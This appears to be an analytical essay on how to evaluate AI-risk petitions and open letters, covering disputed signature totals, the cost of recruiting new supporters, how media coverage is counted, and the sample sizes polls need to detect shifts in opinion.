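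Audience figures don't change the signature total, but they can make a campaign look much bigger than it is. Team Human lists the channels behind its 300 million subscribers, and three of them, Mark Rober (83.1 million), Kurzgesagt (25.6 million) and Rebecca Zamolo (23.3 million), make up about 44%. Zamolo and Matt Slays, who has another 8.9 million, are married and appear in each other's videos, so their audiences probably overlap heavily. Many accounts are also inactive or belong to children, and a creator can sign without making a video. The number of people who watched a launch video would be more useful to report beside the signatures, because dividing signatures by viewers gives the share of viewers who signed.

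### Totals that conflict

FLI gives more than 30,000 signatures for the pause letter, but Struckman and Kupiec had earlier written that it collected over 50,000 in less than two months. My best explanation is that people may have submitted 50,000 signatures, of which FLI approved about 30,000 after vetting.

If so, FLI rejected or never processed about two in five. An evaluator should ask for both numbers, since a high rejection rate suggests that some bad entries also got through.

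The figures for the Statement on Superintelligence conflict more sharply. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 134,015 signatures in its index of open letters on 17 June 2026, but the statement's own site listed 71,390 on 26 July. A running total can't fall by almost half in six weeks unless the organizer deletes names on a huge scale. FLI may count different things on the two pages, for instance by including more partner petitions in the index. But it seems more likely that the counter on the statement's site stopped updating, since the statement's earlier growth suggests it would have had about 71,390 signatures in early November 2025. That makes 134,015 the better estimate, though not a certain one.

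Smaller discrepancies are also common. The headline of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter gives "over 65,000" signatures, while the text below it gives "almost 65,000". The difference doesn't matter for most purposes, but anyone plotting growth should save a dated copy of the counter every day instead of reconstructing the curve from announcements.

### How petitions usually grow

Announced totals are the only record of how the Statement on Superintelligence's signature list grew. On 22 October 2025, the launch day, Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported more than 800 signers, most of whom FLI had presumably recruited in advance. Later that day, FLI announced more than 15,000. Within days, the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA gave a total of more than 29,000. By the end of October, the Center for AI Safety was reporting over 50,000 and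 FLI almost 65,000. The next reliably dated total is 134,015, on 17 June 2026.

After gaining 15,000 signatures on the first day, the statement averaged about 5,500 a day for the rest of October. From then until mid-June it gained about 300 a day, roughly 95% fewer. Daily gains are more informative than the running total, which only goes up. FLI could truthfully have described the petition as still growing throughout, as could the organizer of almost any petition that stays open.

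*Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) followed more than 8,000 petitions to the British government over two years. About 94% never reached the 500 signatures then needed for an official response. Successful petitions mostly grew quickly, and the number of signatures on the first day helped predict the final total. Daily growth was usually tiny, with rare large jumps.

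Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2017), in *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing*, repeated the analysis with hourly data on about 20,000 petitions to the government's later website, which had higher thresholds. Over 99% failed to get the 10,000 signatures needed for a response, and only 0.1% reached the 100,000 needed for a possible debate in Parliament. Their model calculates the new signatures in each hour by multiplying the number already collected by an "outreach factor" and a random factor. The outreach factor fell to 0.1% after ten hours, and after a day a petition's outcome was practically settled.

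By that standard, FLI's statement did extremely well, but the comparison is unfair to the British petitions. Most of them come from individuals with no press office or mailing list, and only British citizens and UK residents can sign them. FLI began with hundreds of prominent names and accepted signatures from anywhere in the world. Its own earlier letters are a better benchmark. An open letter on existential threats that it organized in February 2024 with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, has 2,672 signatures on the same index. The 2025 statement has about 50 times as many, so FLI's reputation and contacts alone can't explain its total.

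The statement also kept growing for longer than the British model predicts, collecting more than three times its first-day total over the next nine days. In the model, new signers come from the attention that earlier signers generate, but FLI could also add new sources of signers after the launch, such as Ekō's supporters, its newsletter, and a video in which the YouTube channel Siliconversations urged viewers to sign. The slower decline in new signatures may therefore reflect continued promotion more than unusual enthusiasm.

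Letters that only certain people can sign grow differently. Early coverage of Pacing the Frontier, the AI company employees' letter of July 2026, gave more than 1,200 signers, and Diario TI found 1,386 on 6 October. The letter gained fewer than 200 names in ten weeks, even though Coxon resigned during that time. Concern inside the companies may still have grown, but the organizers had probably already reached most of the employees who were willing to sign, so the total could not rise much further.

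### From signatures to new supporters

For organizers who use a petition to build their contact list, the number that matters is net new supporters, meaning people who were not already on the list and would not have joined it without the campaign. Finding that number takes several steps, and the count usually shrinks at each one.

The organizer starts by recording where each signer came from. A source code is a label at the end of a link that shows which ad, email or post somebody clicked. The share link for Ekō's "Say No To Reckless AI", on the site Stop the Race to Replace Humans, includes "utm_medium=social" and "utm_campaign=ai_declaration", so Ekō can distinguish signers who came through a friend's post from those who came through an ad. Links in ads for the petition carry codes naming FLI. This suggests that FLI paid for the ads or was otherwise involved in them, but a code is just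 a label somebody typed and can't establish who paid. A link to WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the EU for a temporary pause, has the simpler code "source=bluesky".

Tracking codes record the last click before a signature, which may not be the reason for it. Somebody who sees an ad, thinks about it for a day and then searches for the petition will arrive without an ad code. The opposite error, crediting ads with signatures they didn't cause, is probably larger. Advertising platforms show ads to the users most likely to respond, and many of these people already care about the subject and would have found the petition anyway.

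Next, the organizer removes duplicates and matches the signers against the existing list. A group that emails its petition to its own supporters will get many signatures from them. These may show that the supporters are still interested, but they don't add anybody to the list. Matching by email address alone will count a longtime supporter with a new address as a new person, so it's worth comparing names and postal codes too. If campaign emails lead some existing supporters to unsubscribe, the organizer should also subtract them from the list's growth.

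The group also needs permission to contact the new people. Ekō tells signers that it will keep them updated and that they can opt out at any time. Other groups ask signers to tick a box. The opt-out approach produces a much longer contact list from the same petition, but the list probably includes more people who ignore the emails. Comparing two groups' contact lists is therefore misleading unless both asked for permission in the same way.

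A check after six months removes much of this difference. The organizer should decide in advance what counts as active, such as donating, contacting a lawmaker, attending an event or clicking a link in an email. Opening an email is a poor measure because, since 2021, Apple's mail app has been able to load images in the background, which registers as an open even if nobody reads the message.

The organizer still has to estimate how many supporters would have joined without the campaign. For ads, the organizer can choose some regions at random and not run the ads there. Some platforms can instead withhold the ads from a random group of users, which is more precise because it doesn't depend on regions being similar. In either case, the organizer has to count new supporters the same way in the held-out group as in the group that saw the ads.

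In a hypothetical example, a group randomly divides a country's regions into two halves with equal populations and spends $60,000 on petition ads in one half only. In the half with ads, 92,000 people give 100,000 signatures. Of these people, 55,200 are new to the group's list, 27,600 of those new people agree to be contacted, and 8,280 of those who agree are still active six months later. In the other half, where people could find the petition only by themselves, 3,000 people meet the same criteria. About 3,000 of the 8,280 would therefore have joined without the ads, so the ads added about 5,280 active supporters.

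| Invented example | People or signatures | Ad cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 100,000 | $0.60 |
| Different people | 92,000 | $0.65 |
| New to the list | 55,200 | $1.09 |
| Agreed to be contacted | 27,600 | $2.17 |
| Active after six months | 8,280 | $7.25 |
| Active and would not have joined without the ads | 5,280 | $11.36 |

The organizer could advertise a cost of 60 cents per signature, but each active net new supporter costs almost 19 times as much. That might still be a good price. If the group would otherwise pay $20 to recruit an active supporter at street stalls, the petition is the better choice, though the group could not tell this from the cost per signature.

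The $11.36 is uncertain even in an experiment as clean as this one, because two random halves of a country would differ somewhat without any ads. If past data show that such halves usually differ by up to 1,000 active supporters, the ads brought in between 4,280 and 6,280, at $9.55 to $14.02 each. Signers in the half with ads may also send the petition to friends in the other half, which would raise that half's 3,000 and make the ads look less effective than they were.

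The test also measures only what the ads added. Some of the 3,000 people in the half without ads may have joined because of the petition itself. Estimating the petition's whole effect would require a comparison with a period or place that had no petition, which brings back the problem that the news also affects sign-ups.

### PauseAI's sign-ups in 2026

A surge of volunteers in 2026 at PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, illustrates this problem. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, when PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin. The Guardian published these numbers in an October article, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reprinted. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on the Croatian site srednja.hr, also credits the Guardian for them.

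These figures imply about 50 sign-ups a week before the incident, so PauseAI could truthfully report either a doubling or a rise to almost 14 times the old level, depending on the period. The article also mentions a fourfold jump during August and September, which is plausible as an average over the two months. None of these multiples measures the effect of anything PauseAI did.

The week of Coxon's warning brought about 580 more volunteers than the weeks just before it. The protests may have recruited some of them, but Coxon's posts and the calls for a slowdown that followed may have too. PauseAI could roughly estimate the protests' share by using its own records to compare sign-ups in France, Britain and Germany with those in countries where it held no protest. If sign-ups rose 14-fold everywhere, the protests probably added little. A much bigger rise in the three protest countries would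 suggest that the protests mattered, although PauseAI presumably chose places where it was already strong and the local press was paying attention.

Local issues can also expand a list. The same article reported that Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a 100-year-old charity better known for defending green belt land, had grown its supporter list from 400 to 4,000. Companies plan at least 21 data centers in Scotland, and the charity's new supporters have been investigating cooling systems and the power grid. Their main concern may have little to do with losing control of AI, so the charity may be a poor comparison for an extinction-risk petition.

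PauseAI's numbers also show how much the choice of baseline would matter for Team Human. If a partner group gained 300 volunteers in the campaign's first week, that would be six times PauseAI's usual weekly gain before the summer but less than half its gain in the week of Coxon's warning.

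## Media attention

Media attention is the easiest of the claimed effects to count because articles are dated and searchable. The count can still be wrong by a large factor. It depends on the outlets in the database and the evaluator's search terms, and it may include dozens of copies of the same news agency report.

### Where the counts come from

Evaluators mostly use three free sources. The first is Media Cloud, an academic archive of online news. The user picks a collection of outlets, such as US national newspapers, and enters search terms. The tool returns the number of matching stories per day, as a raw count or as a percentage of all the stories it gathered from those outlets. Stories from outlets outside the collection aren't counted, and if the archive stops receiving one newspaper's stories for a week, the result looks like a drop in coverage.

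GDELT monitors online news worldwide in dozens of languages. Its standard timeline shows matching articles as a share of all the articles GDELT collected in the same period, which corrects for quiet weekends. GDELT also includes far more websites than most people would call news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used it to find 1,218,058 English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They then kept only outlets on a Media Cloud list of national news sources, partly to exclude company blogs, which left 235,636 articles. Two evaluators could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of five for the same subject and period, depending on which outlets they count.

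Google Trends measures searches, so it shows public interest rather than media coverage. It divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest point in the chosen range is 100. The same week can therefore have different values in different charts, and values are comparable only within a single chart. Suppose searches for a petition peak in March and a scandal in July brings ten times as many. The March peak is 100 in a chart that ends in June, but 10 in a chart that runs to August.

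Google Trends reports search interest in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so two values above zero can differ by at most two orders of magnitude. That range is too small to support the claim by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, that Google Trends showed interest in AI "several orders of magnitude" higher after ChatGPT's launch than in the year before.

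### Cleaning the count

Ryazanov and colleagues also searched Google for AI stories on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the year to 31 May 2023. They got 15,539 results and kept 6,055. Of the rest, 4,827 were complete or near-complete duplicates, 4,525 didn't mention AI in the article itself, and 132 were in other languages. Counting every result would have given a total more than two and a half times as high.

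Accidental matches are common because search tools often search the whole web page. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), Fortune's report on the pause letter, never uses the abbreviation "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But by April 2026 the page linked to that week's stories, including one about AGI and jobs, so a search for "AGI" could have counted it. Searches can just as easily miss relevant articles. Kahn mostly wrote "A.I." with periods, as The New York Times does, and some tools treat "A.I." and "AI" as different words.

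Some of the duplicates came from overlapping search terms, and others from sites republishing each other's stories. Whether to remove republished stories depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If 60 local newspapers print one Associated Press report about a petition, readers can find it in 60 places, but only one newsroom decided to report the story. The number of copies depends more on the agency's customers than on interest in the petition, so the main count should include the report only once. The evaluator can give the number of copies separately as a rough measure of reach.

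A campaign can pay to distribute its own press releases, and news databases may include them. For *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 24,827 articles from a commercial news database. About 12% of them (3,076) came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute announcements for a fee. A petition's press release is an output of the campaign, so counting it as coverage would credit the organizers for publishing it.

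The evaluator also needs two searches, a narrow one for stories that mention the petition and a broad one for stories about AI risk in general. The narrow search is easier to interpret because nobody could have written about the petition if it hadn't existed, but reporters might have written about AI risk that week anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 stories mention a petition in its first week, while AI-risk stories as a whole rise from an expected 1,000 to 1,180. The petition then added 180 stories about AI risk, not the 300 a press officer would naturally quote, because the other 120 replaced stories that would have appeared without it.

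Dividing the broad count by the total number of articles the same outlets published corrects for weekends and for outlets that grow or shrink. It doesn't correct for one outlet dominating the count. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analyzed coverage of AI's negative impacts, and 803 of the 2,114 British articles (38%) came from The Guardian. If The Guardian hired two more AI reporters, the British total would rise sharply. Counting the outlets that ran at least one story is a useful check on whether coverage has spread beyond a few outlets.

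Collecting articles as they appear is also much better than collecting them years later. Allaham and colleagues tried to download 163,314 articles and got the text of only 42,853, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. Older pages have had longer to disappear, so a late collection will probably show growth in coverage that didn't happen. Search engines may add to the problem by favoring recent articles. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected dated from the six months before ChatGPT's release. Fox may have largely ignored AI until then, but Google may also have returned fewer of its older stories.

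### Height, duration and the level afterwards

Once the series is clean, the evaluator can describe the spike. In this invented example, AI risk accounts for 20 of every 10,000 stories before a petition, varying between 12 and 28 from day to day. In the ten days from launch, the number is 80, 100, 70, 50, 40, 32, 28, 26, 24 and 24, and it then stays at 24.

The height is the peak minus the baseline, here 80. The peak is also five times the baseline, but that ratio would be much smaller if the baseline had been 60, so it is best to report both numbers. Duration can be measured as the number of days above the usual range, here six, or as the time until the excess over the baseline falls below half its peak, which happens on the fourth day. Because these definitions give different answers, the evaluator should choose one before launch.

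The level at which coverage settles after a spike can matter more than the spike's height. Over the first ten days, the daily excesses sum to 274 stories per 10,000. The lasting increase from 20 to 24 adds only 4 a day, but over the next 80 days that comes to 320, more than the whole spike. This increase is also harder to attribute to the petition, because other events during those three months could have caused it. Few other events can explain a jump within hours of the launch, provided the evaluator has the right launch day.

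### When did the pause letter come out?

Even the launch day of FLI's pause letter is uncertain. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, which Struckman and Kupiec give as its publication date, but the press did not widely report it until about 29 March. Kahn's report went online at 6:34 a.m. Eastern time that day. Weeks before publication, FLI had also asked hundreds of experts to sign, so many of the people most likely to talk to journalists already knew about the letter.

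OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so the choice of date changes both sides of a before-and-after comparison.

| Launch date used | Two-week baseline | First week after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 8–21 March: six days before GPT-4's release and eight from the release onward | 22–28 March: before most reports on the letter |
| 29 March | 15–28 March: entirely after GPT-4's release | 29 March–4 April: the letter, and Italy's order against ChatGPT |

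An evaluator who uses 22 March as the letter's date and a one-week window will find almost no effect on coverage, because the window closes the day before the reports begin. Using 29 March captures the reports, but newspapers were still writing about GPT-4 on every day of the baseline. If that coverage was fading, the baseline will make the letter's effect look too small. A baseline that runs from January to 13 March avoids this problem, but the estimate then includes coverage of GPT-4 as well as of the letter.

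Other events make it harder to measure how much coverage the letter generated in the week after 29 March. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, which led the company to block ChatGPT there for about a month. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay in Time on 29 March arguing that the letter asked for too little. An evaluator should try to exclude coverage of the Italian order, which would probably have appeared without the letter, but keep coverage of the essay, which responded to the letter.

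29 March is the better date for measuring news coverage, because journalists can't react to a letter they haven't seen. A study of whether the letter changed discussions inside AI companies would need an earlier date. In either case, the evaluator should repeat the calculation with the other plausible dates and publish all the results. The narrow search can help, because a daily count of stories that mention the letter shows when coverage started.

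### Studies of the 2023 coverage

Many people involved believed that the pause letter had drawn the press to the subject. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who signed it, told Struckman that it was "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted". Several research groups have analyzed AI coverage from that period, but none of the studies described here isolates the letter's effect, and most addressed other questions.

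Ryazanov and colleagues compared media coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the six months after. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, just over sixfold, although they describe the rise in media attention as tenfold in the abstract. They also used software to label the type of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the label for warnings became three times as common.

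One would expect this change with or without experts' open letters. The second period includes the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter, the Italian order, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and the first two days of CAIS's extinction statement. Comparing the two periods gives the combined effect of all these events and any existing trend. The researchers recorded publication times, so someone could split the second period at 29 March. That would show whether warnings became more common after the pause letter, though not how much of the change the letter caused.

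Weekly data make it easier to link coverage to individual events. Xian and colleagues sorted their articles, published from January 2018 to November 2023, into ten topics and looked for weekly peaks. They tentatively linked a February 2023 peak in corporate technology stories to Google's Bard and Microsoft's new Bing. They linked another peak, in stories on regulation and security, to a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May. They did not list either 2023 letter as an explanation for any peak.

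That omission is weak evidence that the letters had little effect on coverage. The search terms were "large language model" and the names of particular models, so the search would have missed a story about AI causing human extinction that used none of them. The researchers also explained the peaks by looking for notable events nearby, and a busy period usually has several. For example, Hinton's resignation became public on 1 May, three days before the White House meeting.

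The paper refers to the "weeks of" 12 February, 19 February and 7 May, all Sundays, but it is unclear whether the weeks start or end on those dates. The Bard announcement on 6 February came before the first peak if they start then, but during it if they end then. The same ambiguity could determine whether a campaign launched on a Wednesday appears to have an effect, so daily data are safer.

In the Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), people sorted articles by the type of risk they argued about. The number of articles increased sharply from January 2023, but most of the increase in risk articles concerned short-term risks. Articles on long-term risks, the subject of the petitions, increased only modestly, and most articles overall made no central argument about risk. Allaham and colleagues had an AI model summarize the negative impacts in their sample, and existential risks ranked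 fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. A University of Nottingham blog post reported just over 2,000 English-language articles on AI and existential risk in the news database Nexis between 2005 and 2023, about 200 of them in British newspapers.

Few news stories are about extinction, so evaluators can more easily detect the effect of a petition that adds 50. For the same reason, a large rise in general AI coverage is weak evidence that coverage of extinction has changed.

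All these data end before October 2025, so they don't cover the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute named outlets that reported on the statement but gave no count and no baseline for comparison. An evaluator would have to build a time series of coverage from Media Cloud or GDELT. It could show how many separate stories mentioned the statement, how quickly they stopped, and whether AI risk took up a larger share of the news that week than in the surrounding weeks. Attributing any increase to the statement would still require one of the designs described earlier, such as a comparison with a similar topic.

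### The strongest evidence that coverage matters

Counting articles is useful mainly if coverage changes something else. The best evidence that it does comes from the study by King and colleagues described earlier, in which groups of outlets ran stories in one of two weeks, chosen at random.

The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, each with two to five outlets and one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. On average, the outlets published 7.72 articles in the policy area in weeks without the stories and 10.66 in weeks with them, so each experiment added about three articles.

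On the first day, those three articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the policy area by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts, and the number of people posting by 23.9%. The effect shrank to about zero by the sixth day. The articles led to 13,166 extra posts in total. The usual figure of about 63% is that total as a share of one normal day's posts, and it's easy to misread as the increase across the week, which was 10.4%.

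The estimate is also uncertain. Because each experiment was expensive, the researchers kept adding new ones until the result was statistically significant, which tends to make estimates too high. They roughly calculate a plausible range from about zero to about twice the estimate, but consider values near the middle much more likely.

The experiment produced roughly 4,500 posts per additional article, but multiplying that figure by the number of articles about a petition does not show how many posts the petition caused. For a campaign with 500 articles (an invented number), the result would be more than two million posts. The main problem is that the experiment randomized articles, not petitions. It can suggest what happens once newspapers publish more about a subject, but the evaluator still has to find out how many of the 500 articles the petition added. The five-hundredth article in a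 week also probably adds far fewer posts than the third, since many of its readers have already seen the news.

The researchers also deliberately picked quiet weeks and subjects that could wait, while AI petitions often launch in the middle of breaking news. A story competing with a break-in at Hugging Face might get less attention, or it might get more because people are already talking about AI. Most of the outlets were small, and many, such as The Nation and In These Times, have a clear political position and loyal readers. The New York Times would presumably have a larger effect. The researchers saw discussion of water quality rise by more than 300% in one day after one of its stories on fracking, but that was a single case without randomization.

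Post counts also don't measure opinions. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) found, in four experiments with a large German news site, that whether a story was true or false had large effects on readers' factual beliefs but roughly none on their political attitudes and policy preferences.

### Criticism is coverage too

Counts of media stories include critical coverage. The Guardian's story about false signatures would add one to the total, and so would Kahn's article on the pause letter, which an organizer could fairly include in a list of coverage. Kahn's article quotes three prominent critics. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". The linguist Emily Bender said the letter fed the hype around AI, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspected it would benefit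 the companies it was supposed to restrain.

Counting stories doesn't show whether critical coverage helped the campaign. Criticism can make readers distrust a petition, or it can be how they first learn that some experts want a pause. Bender's objection is especially hard to classify. She thinks AI is doing serious harm through the concentration of power and damage to the information ecosystem. A story that quotes her is therefore about AI risk, but it directs readers away from the risks FLI emphasized.

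Software that scores articles as positive or negative doesn't show whether they take a petition seriously. Xian and colleagues rated 28% of their articles positive and 66% neutral, using a model trained on tweets that got about 72% of a standard test set right. The score reflects the tone of the words, so a sympathetic report headlined "Scientists warn AI could end humanity" may well be rated negative, while a cheerful column mocking the letter may be rated positive. An index in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) measures how far newspapers present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. A petition could raise this index, but the index doesn't measure whether newspapers took the petition seriously.

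For a petition, it is better to have people read a sample of perhaps 200 stories that mention it. They can record whether each story states the demand correctly, whether the headline is about the demand or a famous signer, who gets quoted, and whether any criticism is aimed at the demand or at the people making it. Two readers should code the same stories independently. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people judge whether AI was the source of danger in 400 sentences. The two agreed more than 75% of the time, and both found that the share of sentences presenting AI as the source had roughly doubled after ChatGPT's launch. Judging whether an article is favorable to a petition is probably harder, so the evaluator should report how often the readers disagreed. Saving each story on the day it appears also helps. Fortune added the comments from Ng, Bender and Narayanan to Kahn's article after publication,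 so people who read it early that morning saw a more favorable story than those who read it that evening.

The position that news coverage takes may affect what people say afterwards. In the experiment by King and colleagues, both supporters and opponents of the articles' positions posted more, but the balance of opinion moved about 2.3 percentage points toward the position in the articles. The shift was statistically significant only when the researchers combined five or six days of data. If the effect also holds for petitions, a launch that brings hundreds of mostly critical stories could increase discussion of AI risk but make it less favorable to the petition.

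## Public opinion

A petition that gets into the news might also change public opinion, and organizers often look for proof in polls. They will rarely find it, even if the petition worked, because an ordinary poll is too small to detect the change a petition is likely to cause.

### Why polls miss the effect

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults whether they support a pause in AI development, and asks another 1,000 the same question a month later. Even if nobody has changed their mind, the two results will usually differ a little, because the pollster reached different people. If about half the public supports a pause, the difference will be up to about 4.4 percentage points in 95 of every 100 such pairs of polls:

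margin of error for the change = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.044

Here p is the share of people who support a pause and n is the number of respondents in each poll.

Before paying for polls, an organizer should work out the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that a survey of a given size would usually detect. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of respondents needed in each poll is

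n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

where d is the true change. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. A change of five points takes about 1,570 respondents per poll. Two polls of 1,000 can reliably detect only a change of about 6.3 points.

A five-point shift in opinion would be large for a petition, and most people never hear of one. If a fifth of the public hears of a petition and it shifts their opinion by five points, the national figure changes by only one point. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change being measured, so detecting a one-point change takes 25 times as many people as detecting a five-point change.

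| Share of the public that hears of the petition (each moved 5 points) | National change | Respondents needed per poll |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 6,270 |
| 20% | 1 point | 39,200 |
| 5% | 0.25 points | 627,200 |

Real polls need even more respondents, because pollsters give extra weight to groups that answered less often, which makes the results noisier. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March, the simple formula would have given a margin of ±2.7 points, but the researchers calculated ±3.5. Weighting had multiplied the variance by 1.68, a ratio called the design effect. With the same design effect, the 39,200 respondents in the table become about 65,900. Online polls of likely voters can be noisier still. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20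 February, has a margin of ±4.7 points, so two polls like it could differ by 6.6 points by chance.

The Annenberg survey reached 659 people between 17 February and 1 March and another 671 between 9 and 20 March. FLI's site dates its Pro-Human AI Declaration to 4 March, between the two periods. Comparing the two groups is a weak test of the declaration's effect on opinion, because the margin of error for the difference between them is about seven points and the comparison would usually detect only a change of ten points or more.

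Surveying the same people twice requires a smaller sample than surveying different people each time, because most people give the same answer both times and the differences between people cancel out. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.7, the sample needed to detect a one-point change falls by 70%, to about 11,800. However, answering questions about AI may lead people to pay more attention to the subject.

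A larger sample also doesn't remove confounders. If 39,200 people had answered a poll in early September 2026 and again in late October, the pollster could probably have detected a one-point change, but could not have determined whether it came from Team Human, Coxon's resignation, the White House accord or the midterm campaign. Comparing people who have heard of the petition with people who haven't wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the two groups differed beforehand. In a late-2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People who follow AI closely are probably also the most likely to come across a petition about it.

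### Heard of it, agree with it, worried, or a priority

Organizers and journalists often mix up four things a poll can measure: whether people have heard of a campaign, whether they agree with its text, whether they worry about AI, and how high they rank AI among the country's problems. A campaign can change one of these without changing the others.

Awareness of the campaign is the most useful of the four for an evaluator because it supplies the exposure figure in the table above. People sometimes claim to have heard of things that don't exist, so the pollster should also ask about an invented petition. If 20% say they have heard of the real petition and 8% say they have heard of the invented one, true awareness of the real one is probably about 13%, or (0.20 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08).

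Agreement is easy to get in a poll, since respondents can support a proposal they first hear of in the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found in 2023 that far more Americans supported than opposed measures to curb certain kinds of AI. But respondents also reported worrying about AI only a little, and few picked it as the top threat to humanity's existence.

The gap between how many people worry about AI and how many treat it as a priority can be even larger. Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, so only about 2% thought it was likely and listed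 AI.

Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and lets them answer in their own words. The category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", got 1% in September 2026, compared with 30% for the government and poor leadership. The technology category has not exceeded 1% since March. September's interviews apparently began on the 1st, a week before Coxon resigned, so they may reflect only part of the reaction to his warning.

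A campaign that wants to put pressure on politicians probably needs to move this number more than the others. Sampling error is also smaller for such a low number, because p(1 − p) is small when p is near zero. Two polls of 1,000 people would usually detect a rise from 1% to 3%. However, the published table rounds to whole percentages, so it would not show a rise from 0.6% to 1.4%.

### How wording and sponsors move the numbers

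Question wording can greatly change the level of support a poll finds for an AI ban. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, covers a poll of 1,007 likely voters interviewed on 10 and 11 June. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. An organizer and an AI company could therefore truthfully cite the same poll as showing 63% and 21% support for a ban, respectively.

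Support for local bans on data centers fell from 57% to 38% when an AI Policy Institute poll offered standards as an alternative. Most one-off polls on AI offer no middle option, so the support they show for a campaign's proposed ban will include many people who would settle for less.

Agree-or-disagree questions have a different problem, since some people will agree with almost any reasonable statement. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll summarized by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with its advance. A person can believe both, but campaigns and AI companies would each quote only the figure that supports their position.

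A poll's answer options can also affect how much support it finds. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, asked Americans whether AI labs should pause for six months, as the pause letter demanded. Only 24% said yes, but 61% said yes or maybe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put support for the same pause at about 60%. The samples also differed, but a poll without a "maybe" option could plausibly turn 24% support into a majority.

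A poll's sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything, by choosing what to ask and which results to publish.

In FLI's own poll, 64% wanted superintelligence to wait, which is close to the main demand of the 2025 statement. This number is probably about right for the question, since Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with FLI, write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used the same poll to make a much less well supported claim, saying in Hardin's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The release gives 5% as the share who support the status quo of unregulated development, and the 95% appears to be everyone else, which would include people who want light regulation along with fast development and anyone who had no opinion.

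The second is the 68% that Team Human cites, which comes from a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Because the question covered both the pause and the ban, the result can't show how many people want only one. The firm published the poll on 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, so most or all of the interviews probably came before the surge in concern that followed.

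Roussel and colleagues cite polls as evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. One is a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were concerned about AI causing extinction. YouGov (2025) found the same share in June 2025. Neither poll can show a trend on its own, because each asked its question once.

### Polls that repeat the same question

Our World in Data says long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, but several pollsters have repeated at least one question. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks employed people how concerned they are that AI will make their job obsolete. The Existential Risk Observatory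 asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts those who mention AI unprompted.

| Pollster and answer | Results |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
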